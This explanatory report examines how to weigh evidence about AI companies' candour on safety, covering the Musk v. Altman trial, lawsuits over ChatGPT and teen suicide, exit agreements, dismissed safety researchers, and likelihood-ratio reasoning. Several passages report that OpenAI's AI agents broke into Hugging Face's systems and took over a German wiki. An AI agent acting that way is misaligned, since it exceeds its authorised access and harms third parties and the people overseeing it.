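OpenAI's lawyers then got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That helped OpenAI by making Musk a less convincing defender of safety. But it doesn't contradict her criticism, because a company can have an unreliable review process and still be more careful than a rival. Her willingness to give an answer that hurt the side that had called her makes her criticism more credible. Her answer is weaker evidence about xAI, because she called her own view speculative, though the AI Safety Index separately ranked OpenAI above xAI.

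Campbell had also signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return. She said she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Without this explanation, OpenAI could have presented her signature as evidence that she trusted Altman.

Two news reports of her cross-examination differ, and someone who read only one would miss part of her view. TechCrunch reports that she accepted that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build artificial general intelligence. Piedmont Exedra reports that she said computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She may well have said both, since she could think that OpenAI didn't have to build the technology itself to achieve the mission.

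Cross-examination also exposed weaknesses in Musk's testimony. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk had given a different account under oath of what he had read in a 2018 term sheet, according to another Piedmont Exedra report. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. The usual terms are "system card" and "model card", so he may not have recognised the phrase. His answer is weak evidence about xAI's safety work, but it is a little embarrassing because he had made safety central to his public case.

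### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The judge had decided before the trial that the jury would be advisory, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reports. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for both claims. The judge agreed and immediately dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

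Nobody ruled on whether Altman had been candid. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline. They didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, or whether Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival, as OpenAI argued in its defence.

Both sides nevertheless presented the result as support for their story. Savitt said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. The jury found neither. Law360's article opens by reporting that the jury "cleared" OpenAI and its executives, and a reader who stopped there would miss the explanation that the claims were filed too late.

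Musk testified that he recognised the breach only in late 2022, after news of a $10 billion investment by Microsoft. WNYC interprets the verdict to mean that jurors thought he had noticed the relevant actions more than three years before he sued. If he had, OpenAI had not hidden its change of direction from one well-informed founder. That has little bearing on what Altman told his board about safety reviews.

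Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether Altman was candid. A court could have found that he openly broke a charitable trust, or that he kept to its terms while misleading his directors about other matters.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on competition law. The court does not appear to have ruled. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the judge treated the deadline as a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn factual findings. Even if Musk wins, the likely result is more proceedings, so a ruling on Altman's honesty is far off, if it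 comes at all.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The public may eventually learn more about safety testing from a lawsuit by a user's family. Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman had brought forward the 2024 release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

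Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The family also accuses OpenAI of weakening its instructions to the model before the launch, which is easier to check because the instructions are in writing. TIME quotes guidelines from July 2022 telling ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. The May 2024 version told it not to "change or quit the conversation", while also forbidding it to encourage self-harm. This is good evidence that the instructions changed, but the documents alone don't show why. The family's lawyer says OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, but the company might have thought that abruptly ending such a conversation would do more harm.

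In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those arguments are mainly about what caused his death and don't establish how thoroughly OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The family has asked for a jury trial, but the case does not appear to have reached one, and no court appears to have decided whether the testing was inadequate. If discovery produces the test schedule and any objections from safety staff, those documents will be far more useful than the complaint.

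Other families have since made similar allegations. Two complaints from Tech Justice Law, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. Both quote the same unnamed employee, who remarked that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The employee "admitted" this in one complaint and "revealed" it in the other, and both verbs suggest that the remark is an established fact. A reader who sees it in several lawsuits may also think that several witnesses support it, although it comes from one person.

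Discovery also burdens the people who sue. OpenAI reportedly asked the Raines for a list of who attended Adam's memorial, which their lawyers called "intentional harassment", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*. Families with good evidence may decide not to sue or may settle early, and the public then never sees what the company would have had to produce.

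### Subpoenas from state attorneys general

State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. After the Hugging Face attack, Iowa led a coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in early August 2026. The State Attorneys General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asks the company to preserve relevant documents and warns that it "may have violated" state and federal law, but makes no finding that it did.

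On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws. In the announcement, the Attorney General accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight", although the investigation had only begun. California also issued subpoenas and sued in November after a dispute about them.

Investigators can subpoena internal messages that OpenAI never gave to METR or Redwood Research, but the public may not see them unless a state sues or publishes a report. Another group of attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI in June, a month before the attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said then that it was cooperating, but that statement was not a response to the August letter or to Alabama.

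### Citing a court document

A full citation lets a reader find the exact page. The order to publish exhibits daily, for instance, is in *Musk v. Altman*, No. 4:24-cv-04722-YGR (N.D. Cal.), Dkt. 446, filed 16 March 2026, page 3. "N.D. Cal." is the federal court for northern California, and "Dkt." gives the document's number in the court's file. Before relying on any court document, check the following:

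- **Type:** Plaintiffs allege, witnesses testify and courts find. Choose the verb that fits the document.
- **Version:** Use the latest complaint, and check whether the judge has dismissed the claim or the plaintiff has dropped it.
- **Speaker:** Name the witness, the lawyer who asked the question and the side that lawyer represented.
- **Knowledge:** Say whether the witness saw or heard the event directly.
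- **Context:** Read the pages before and after a quotation, and say if only excerpts are public. Include any assumption that an expert was asked to make.
- **Gaps:** Mention redactions, sealed exhibits and refusals to answer if they affect the point.
- **Origin:** Trace a repeated quotation to the first person who reported it, and count it once.
- **Outcome:** State the exact question the court decided and whether an appeal is possible or pending.
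- **Proceeding:** Confirm that the document belongs to the right case. xAI has its own appeal against OpenAI in the Ninth Circuit, about trade secrets, as MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports.

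## Weighing what former and dismissed staff say

Most people who leave an AI company never testify under oath, where a lawyer could make them answer questions. Instead, they write essays, give interviews or post on social media, and choose what to tell within limits set by their contracts. To weigh their accounts, a reader needs to know what they were free to say.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from ever criticising the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected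 to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Vox published more documents on 22 May, including the incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's equity. Altman had signed these papers in April 2023, and they gave OpenAI several ways to cancel a former employee's stake or block its sale. Departing staff received letters telling them to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. One signatory of those letters was Jason Kwon, whose advice about GPT-4 Turbo later became part of the case against Altman.

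Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause, and he could have known that OpenAI had the power to cancel equity without knowing that staff were using it to get signatures. An email in which a lawyer explained the clause to him, or a complaint from a departing employee, would be much better evidence. But OpenAI had put the terms in front of him thirteen months earlier, so he has less of an excuse if he didn't know.

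Within a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard paperwork. It told former employees they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and it released them from the promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual. That exception probably covers a few senior people who negotiated their own terms, and outsiders can't tell who they are.

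In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### The Right to Warn letter and the rules since

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI, including four who still worked there, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped the people who knew most about AI risks from warning the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

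The signatories asked companies not to ban or punish criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be free to raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most ambitious request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

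The companies have since met some of these requests. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clauses themselves. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of seven companies, only OpenAI had published such a policy in full. California's SB 53 now requires every large developer to run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. None of the main companies appears to have promised to tolerate people publishing confidential information as a last resort.

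Ordinary confidentiality terms still apply to people who leave. A former employee can write that a company rushed its safety tests, but usually can't publish the test schedule. These terms allow opinions but restrict many of the details an outsider would need to check them. A vague accusation may therefore rest on specific evidence, but readers can't credit evidence they haven't seen.

### David Robinson's resignation

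David Robinson left OpenAI in late September 2026, after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough". He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework. Some coverage inflated his position. One Chinese news report called him the head of the safety systems team, but the OpenAI spokesperson it quoted said he had once been responsible for policy planning and had worked on safety transparency.

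Robinson's actual job makes him a better witness on candour than the grander title would. People who compile system cards normally see results before the public does, and know which sections arrived late and who asked for cuts. Robinson may know whether OpenAI ever made the loss-of-control assessments that were missing from its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. But in the widely quoted passages of his essay, he writes about how careful OpenAI is and does not accuse the company of hiding or misreporting a result.

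Outsiders could already confirm most of his factual claims. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which the company calls iterative deployment. He also cited its failure to stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which OpenAI's technical report confirms. As an insider, he adds the explanation that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take enough care as a result. He watched a dozen launches up close, so this deserves more weight than the same remark from a journalist, but it is still his interpretation.

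Robinson's view that "culture is broken", which he repeated to NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), is an opinion. His statement that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these will grow as models get more capable, is a forecast. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and use layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. His years at OpenAI help him say what the company lacks, but they don't make him an authority on whether nuclear engineering methods would work for AI.

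*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. All of this could be true and Robinson could still be right about his years there. A stronger reply would have been that OpenAI shelved a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests in the week his essay appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it always puts the launch first. But one cancelled launch, while Congress and several states were watching, doesn't refute what he said about the previous twelve.

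Some commenters online wanted a rule requiring people who leave an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much of its equity they hold and how much they have sold. That information would be useful, but it wouldn't settle how far to trust them. If Robinson still holds shares, he stood to lose money by criticising OpenAI. He could speak without that risk if he has sold them, but that doesn't make what he says false. He described his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices", and he was criticising a process he had helped to run, both of which count slightly in his favour.

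### Jacob Coxon's warning

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision and that his resignation caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field.

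The warning about extinction is a forecast. Anthropic staff may see new models months before the public does, which helps them judge what the next models will be able to do. It helps much less in judging whether those models will kill everyone, because nobody has experience to base that on. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, while judging current models to be low-risk. So Coxon is not alone among his colleagues in his fear, though people who work together and read the same papers don't form such views independently.

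Hubinger's estimate has some bearing on candour because Anthropic would be giving different audiences different accounts if its safety leaders privately feared extinction while the company told regulators that there was little to worry about. Hubinger published his number under his own name while still employed there, which is some evidence that Anthropic does not make its staff hide such views. METR agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but this doesn't contradict Coxon, because his warning is about where the technology is heading.

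The weight of his charge of irresponsible conduct depends on which company he means. He could know firsthand what Anthropic did in the parts of the company where he worked. He was an outsider to OpenAI and worked for its closest rival, so he probably knew little more about OpenAI's conduct than a careful newspaper reader.

The charge of irresponsibility may also follow from the forecast. Anyone who thinks advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everybody may call every company that builds it irresponsible, even one that publishes all its test results. A reader who thinks the danger is remote could then reject the charge without disputing any facts about Anthropic. Coxon's account would be most useful for judging candour if it described specific events he saw, such as managers ignoring a warning or a risk report leaving out a result.

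Anthropic's leaders share some of Coxon's alarm. Constantin notes that Dario Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and that Altman backed the plan. Coxon and his former employer therefore seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether a company that recognizes it should keep building AI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt soon carried the story, but all four relied on the *Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

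The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough. On 8 October they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted a separate account on X. OpenAI replied on X the next day.

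| Point in dispute | OpenAI's public position | The researchers' account | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | The three mishandled information more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood | His messages to METR, and any instructions his managers gave him |
| Balesni's contact with other companies and safety groups | No details | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | His emails with them, and the material before and after he edited it |
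| Wang's access to an executive's email | No details | She had permission, asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and opened one sensitive email by accident | IT requests, mailbox logs and her message to the executive |
| An article in *The Information* about Astra | No public accusation | None of them was the source | Possibly nothing, since a leak can leave no record |
| A memo at board level | No details | Rumours link them to it, but OpenAI never raised it with them | The investigation file and notes of the exit meetings |
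| Whether the rules were clear | They "violated clear policies" | OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation | Dated versions of the policies |
| The reason for the dismissals | "Not about safety concerns or speaking out" | OpenAI used pretexts | Messages between the people who decided, and OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches |

Wang's case is the easiest to check. She admits she opened a sensitive email in someone else's inbox, and says she told the executive within minutes and flagged the access to IT again. OpenAI's mailbox logs would show how many messages she opened, and its IT system should have the date of her first request. If these records support her account, OpenAI would need some other reason to call her conduct a breach of trust.

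Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. Korbak is therefore probably right about the reason OpenAI gave him. That does not settle whether he broke a rule, and his messages would be the best evidence on that question.

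Both sides could be partly right about the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear policy on confidential information but no clear guidance on how it applied when the company had invited METR to read its records. If so, the dated policies would show a general rule that Korbak broke and a gap he had to fill with his own judgement. The letter's request for written rules on working with outside safety groups would then make sense whatever he did.

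OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information it thinks the three mishandled. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect details like that. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, wrote that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. He added that the kind of information mattered a great deal in deciding whether such a damaging step was justified.

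Employee privacy and the risk of a lawsuit might explain why OpenAI has said so little in public, but not why it would give the researchers no details. Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing, and Balesni has invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. OpenAI could reply privately, and the three researchers could then decide whether to publish the reply.

### Evidence of retaliation

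The researchers infer that OpenAI was punishing them; none of them reports hearing an executive say so. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as writing that he believed the company had dismissed the researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo is evidence of what OpenAI told its staff, but it is little evidence of the motive, because the leader wrote it after the dismissals, when the company already needed a defence.

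The timing of the dismissals looks bad for OpenAI. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and two co-authors, 2026) points out that they came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which commits it to working with an outside auditor. It concludes that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. That is a clear contradiction only if the people who received the information were the evaluators OpenAI had invited in, and OpenAI has not said who received it. Koch and the co-authors also help whistleblowers speak out, which gives them reason to see the dismissed staff as whistleblowers.

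Representative Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, was more cautious, writing on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. The dismissals may therefore have been lawful even if they were unwise, and a court might never have to examine the reasons for them. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty House Democrats asked Altman later in October to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on new models in place until independent oversight existed. Their letter put pressure on OpenAI, but it is not further evidence of what happened.

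Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. The work didn't end, as METR was part of OpenAI's November pilot. The pilot's access was narrower than Altman had promised, but no public evidence links this to the dismissals.

Their claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is largely secondhand, because the three no longer work there. Wang wrote that they were "hearing" about rumours meant to discredit them. A current employee could confirm the claim from experience, but one who is afraid might well not do so. METR could say what Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment to NPR, and it needs OpenAI's cooperation for its work.

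### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said he shared the memo with some directors after a serious security incident, and that the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

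By his account, the alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about safety and security that he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security and noted that it had told the board about the 2023 forum breach before he joined.

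In both years OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information, the researchers replied that they had removed sensitive details before sharing documents with outside experts, and OpenAI denied that their safety concerns played any part. We would expect this resemblance if the company uses leak investigations to get rid of inconvenient employees. We would also expect it if OpenAI enforces strict secrecy on everyone, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do and would break the rules more often. OpenAI's records of other cases could distinguish between these explanations. If product staff who shared comparable documents received only a warning, the researchers' suspicion would look much more plausible.

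Aschenbrenner's account is more useful to an outsider in one respect, because he identified the document and the sentence that OpenAI objected to. Anyone who saw the document could judge whether that sentence contained a secret serious enough to justify a dismissal. In the 2026 case, only Wang has described a specific event in comparable detail.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Most people who leave an AI company say nothing memorable about it. Those who leave contented may post a few kind words, which newspapers don't report. Someone who resigns in protest has a reason to write an essay that editors will want to print. Because of this selection effect, the accounts that reach the public are not a fair sample of what former staff think.

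A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 people leave a company's safety teams, of whom 20 think it reckless and 80 are content. If 10 of the critics and 2 of the others speak publicly, 10 of the 12 public accounts are critical, even though most of those who left were content. If exit agreements then silence most of the critics, so that only 2 of them speak, half of the accounts are favourable and the company looks much better, with no change in what the former staff think.

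OpenAI's old exit agreements barred staff from mentioning the agreements themselves, so outsiders didn't know to allow for them. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both spoke after refusing to sign, and Aschenbrenner said that refusing cost him close to $1 million in equity. Their willingness to give up that much shows that they were sincere, though they could still be mistaken. It also suggests that others with the same worries, and with mortgages or children, signed and took the money.

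Former staff still have reasons not to criticize the company now that the clause has gone. Those who hold equity lose money if their criticism hurts the company. Former staff may also want to work at a rival that would hesitate to hire a known critic, or may fear a lawsuit over what counts as confidential. Dismissed staff have an incentive to speak out whether or not they broke the rules, because a public explanation may be the only way to rescue their reputation.

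Safety teams attract people who already worry about AI, so a safety researcher's alarm is weaker evidence than the same alarm from a sales manager who had never thought about the subject before joining. Safety researchers do see more of the relevant evidence, which partly makes up for this.

A reader can correct for some of this by finding out how many people could have seen an event and how many of them have described it. An investigator who chooses whom to interview, as WilmerHale did, can correct for more of it by reaching people who would never have volunteered.

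### What serving staff add

Current employees know what is happening now, and colleagues can contradict them if they are wrong. They also have more to lose than former staff. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand staff at the leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI.

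A petition takes a minute to sign, and having hundreds of other signers protects each person, so it can attract people who would never write an essay for *The Atlantic*. It shows that concern about speed extends well beyond the handful who resigned. But the signers are self-selected, and OpenAI employs thousands of people. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or simply not found the time.

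Signing the petition was also less risky than it might appear, at least at OpenAI. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, reprints a reporter's notes from Altman's visit to Congress that summer, according to which he called the petition "very important" and said that OpenAI had taken part in the "language". Employees who sign something their chief executive praises are not defying him, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of a revolt. It is a somewhat better guide to what staff believe, because fewer supporters would have been too frightened to sign.

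The signatories asked for a policy. They did not allege that OpenAI had hidden a test result or misled its board, so their 394 signatures are not evidence for such an allegation when someone else makes it. The same caution applies to the November 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return.

Testimony from a few current employees with specific knowledge can be better evidence than hundreds of signatures. The OpenAI researchers who told METR and Redwood Research about the earlier message boards were describing events in their own work, and the investigators could compare their answers with thousands of messages. OpenAI had agreed to those conversations, so the researchers did not have to guess whether they would lose their jobs for speaking. After the dismissals in October, staff in the same position may be less sure that they can speak safely.

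## Combining the evidence

When a company's candour is disputed, outsiders usually have a few incomplete accounts, a denial, and silence from many others. They can assess the dispute more reliably by stating the exact claim, listing other explanations, grading each source's reliability, and tracing each account to its origin before combining the evidence. Counting accusers against defenders is a poor method because five people may be repeating one person's story.

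### Stating the claim and its rivals

Nobody can test the claim that OpenAI isn't open about safety, because almost any fact could count for or against it. A testable claim says who withheld or misstated what, from whom, and when. One example is the claim that the people who approved OpenAI's report of 26 August 2026 knew its agents had taken over a German wiki, and left this out to protect the company's image. Anyone can confirm the omission by reading the report. There is some evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki by June, but no evidence that the people who approved the report knew, and we can only guess at their motive.

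The usual rival explanations are ignorance, a judgement that the wiki was unimportant, or a legitimate reason for secrecy. Evidence is useful if it is more probable under one explanation than under the others. OpenAI's knowledge in June makes ignorance less likely but hardly helps to choose among the rest.

It helps to write the claim down before reading further. Otherwise a reader can easily replace "knew" with "should have known" and end up confident about a different claim.

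### Grading the sources

Intelligence services grade their reports with the Admiralty code, which defence and security organisations have used widely since the 1940s (Kelly, Budescu et al., 2025). Each item gets a letter for the reliability of its source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other independent sources) to 5 (improbable). An F means nobody can judge the source, and a 6 means nobody can judge the information. For example, B4 is a doubtful report from a usually reliable source.

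The grades are separate because a source's honesty doesn't establish whether a particular piece of information is true. Even a known liar can hand over a genuine email. Analysts find it hard to keep the two judgements separate and mostly assign matching pairs such as B2 or C3, which suggests that their opinion of the source determines their opinion of the information.

The letter grades also depend on a source's past record. Most people who leave an AI company speak about it publicly only once, so nearly all of them would get an F. It is more useful to ask what access these witnesses had and what they stand to gain if people believe them. The number grades below are judgements, and another reader might reasonably choose a grade one higher or lower.

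| Account | Access | Interest | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: AI agents broke into its systems | Its own logs | Little to gain from announcing a breach | 1: OpenAI later confirmed it |
| Sutskever: he never asked Kwon about the safety review | Firsthand | Weakens his own memo, but helps the company probably paying his lawyers | 2: Kwon could easily contradict it |
| OpenAI: its new monitor would have caught the attack a day earlier | Its own test | Wants to restore confidence | 3: plausible, but no outsider has tested it |
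| Unnamed employee: OpenAI planned a launch party before it knew the model was safe | Unknown | Unknown | 3: one origin, though two lawsuits quote it |
| Coxon: OpenAI acts irresponsibly | Worked for a rival | Gave up his job at that rival | 6: too general to check |

An item earns a 1 only if the confirmation is independent, so the reader has to trace each account before giving it a final grade, which can take a lot of work. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales went through about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies to find out who had first brought it to light. In a number of cases, the press had credited someone else. Sherron Watkins became famous as the whistleblower at the energy company Enron, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, because the scandal was already coming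 out when she added inside information.

They also concede that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists they credit, so the apparent source of a disclosure may not be the original one. A claim can also seem to have several sources when it has only one. For example, the claim about Altman and the Deployment Safety Board reached OpenAI's directors through more than one person, but it came from Murati.

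### Odds and likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a former employee would make a certain accusation with a probability of 60 per cent if it were true and 15 per cent if it were false. The accusation then has a ratio of 4. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply:

**Posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …**

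The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the reader considers this evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of 4 to 1 mean four chances in five, or 80 per cent. The table starts from even odds, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent accounts | 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| One account that two other people repeat | 1 × 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
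| The same, with a separate document that has a ratio of 3 | 1 × 4 × 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The two repeated accounts have a likelihood ratio of 1 because both people would have passed the story on whether or not it was true. Even one modest piece of documentary evidence, such as a calendar entry for the meeting the witness describes, adds more support than both accounts together.

Two witnesses are independent if learning that one has made a claim doesn't change the chance that the other will, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Colleagues rarely meet this standard, since they talk to one another and read the same messages. When witnesses aren't independent, the second account's ratio must be recalculated as how much more probable that account is if the claim is true than if it is false, given what the first witness has already said.

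Even a small chance of a shared mistake can greatly weaken the combined evidence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that, if the claim is false, the same misleading email has fooled all three of the otherwise independent witnesses. The probability of three false accusations rises from about 0.3 per cent to about 5 per cent. The probability of three true ones is still about 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the combined ratio falls from 64 to about 4, the same as for one witness. Anyone who gets a ratio of 64 from the accounts of close colleagues should look for a common source of error before believing the result.

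The same arithmetic shows why a bare denial barely changes the odds. If a company would deny an accusation 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 99 per cent of the time when it is false, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.96, and odds of 12 to 1 that the accusation is true fall only to about 11.5 to 1. A denial backed by a dated record lowers the odds more, because a company would have trouble producing such a record if the accusation were true.

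The prior also matters. With the evidence in the table's last row, a reader who initially gave the claim a one-in-ten chance would move from odds of 1:9 to 12:9, or 57 per cent instead of 92. Serious and detailed accusations usually deserve a lower prior than vague ones, because more things have to be true at once.

Nobody can measure these ratios for a real dispute, and a reader who chooses 4 could as easily have chosen 3 or 6. Estimating them is still useful because it shows which guess most affects the conclusion. In the example, whether the witnesses are independent matters far more than whether each ratio is 3 or 4.

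### What silence is worth

Former employees' silence is evidence that a company has no serious problem, but it is weaker evidence if their contracts discourage them from speaking. Suppose that ten people have left a company, that all ten saw a serious problem, and that each would independently speak publicly about it with a probability of 0.5. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. If nobody has spoken, then almost certainly either the problem didn't exist or some of the ten didn't see it. If their contracts cut each person's probability of speaking to 0.05, the chance that all ten stay silent rises to 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60.

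If there were no problem, all ten would stay silent, assuming that nobody invents one. Starting from even odds, their silence therefore lowers the probability of a problem to about 0.1 per cent in the first case but only to about 37 per cent in the second. These figures are also illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If contracts cut each person's probability of speaking only to 0.3, there would still be less than a 3 per cent chance that all ten would stay silent about a real problem, so their silence would remain strong evidence that nothing was wrong.

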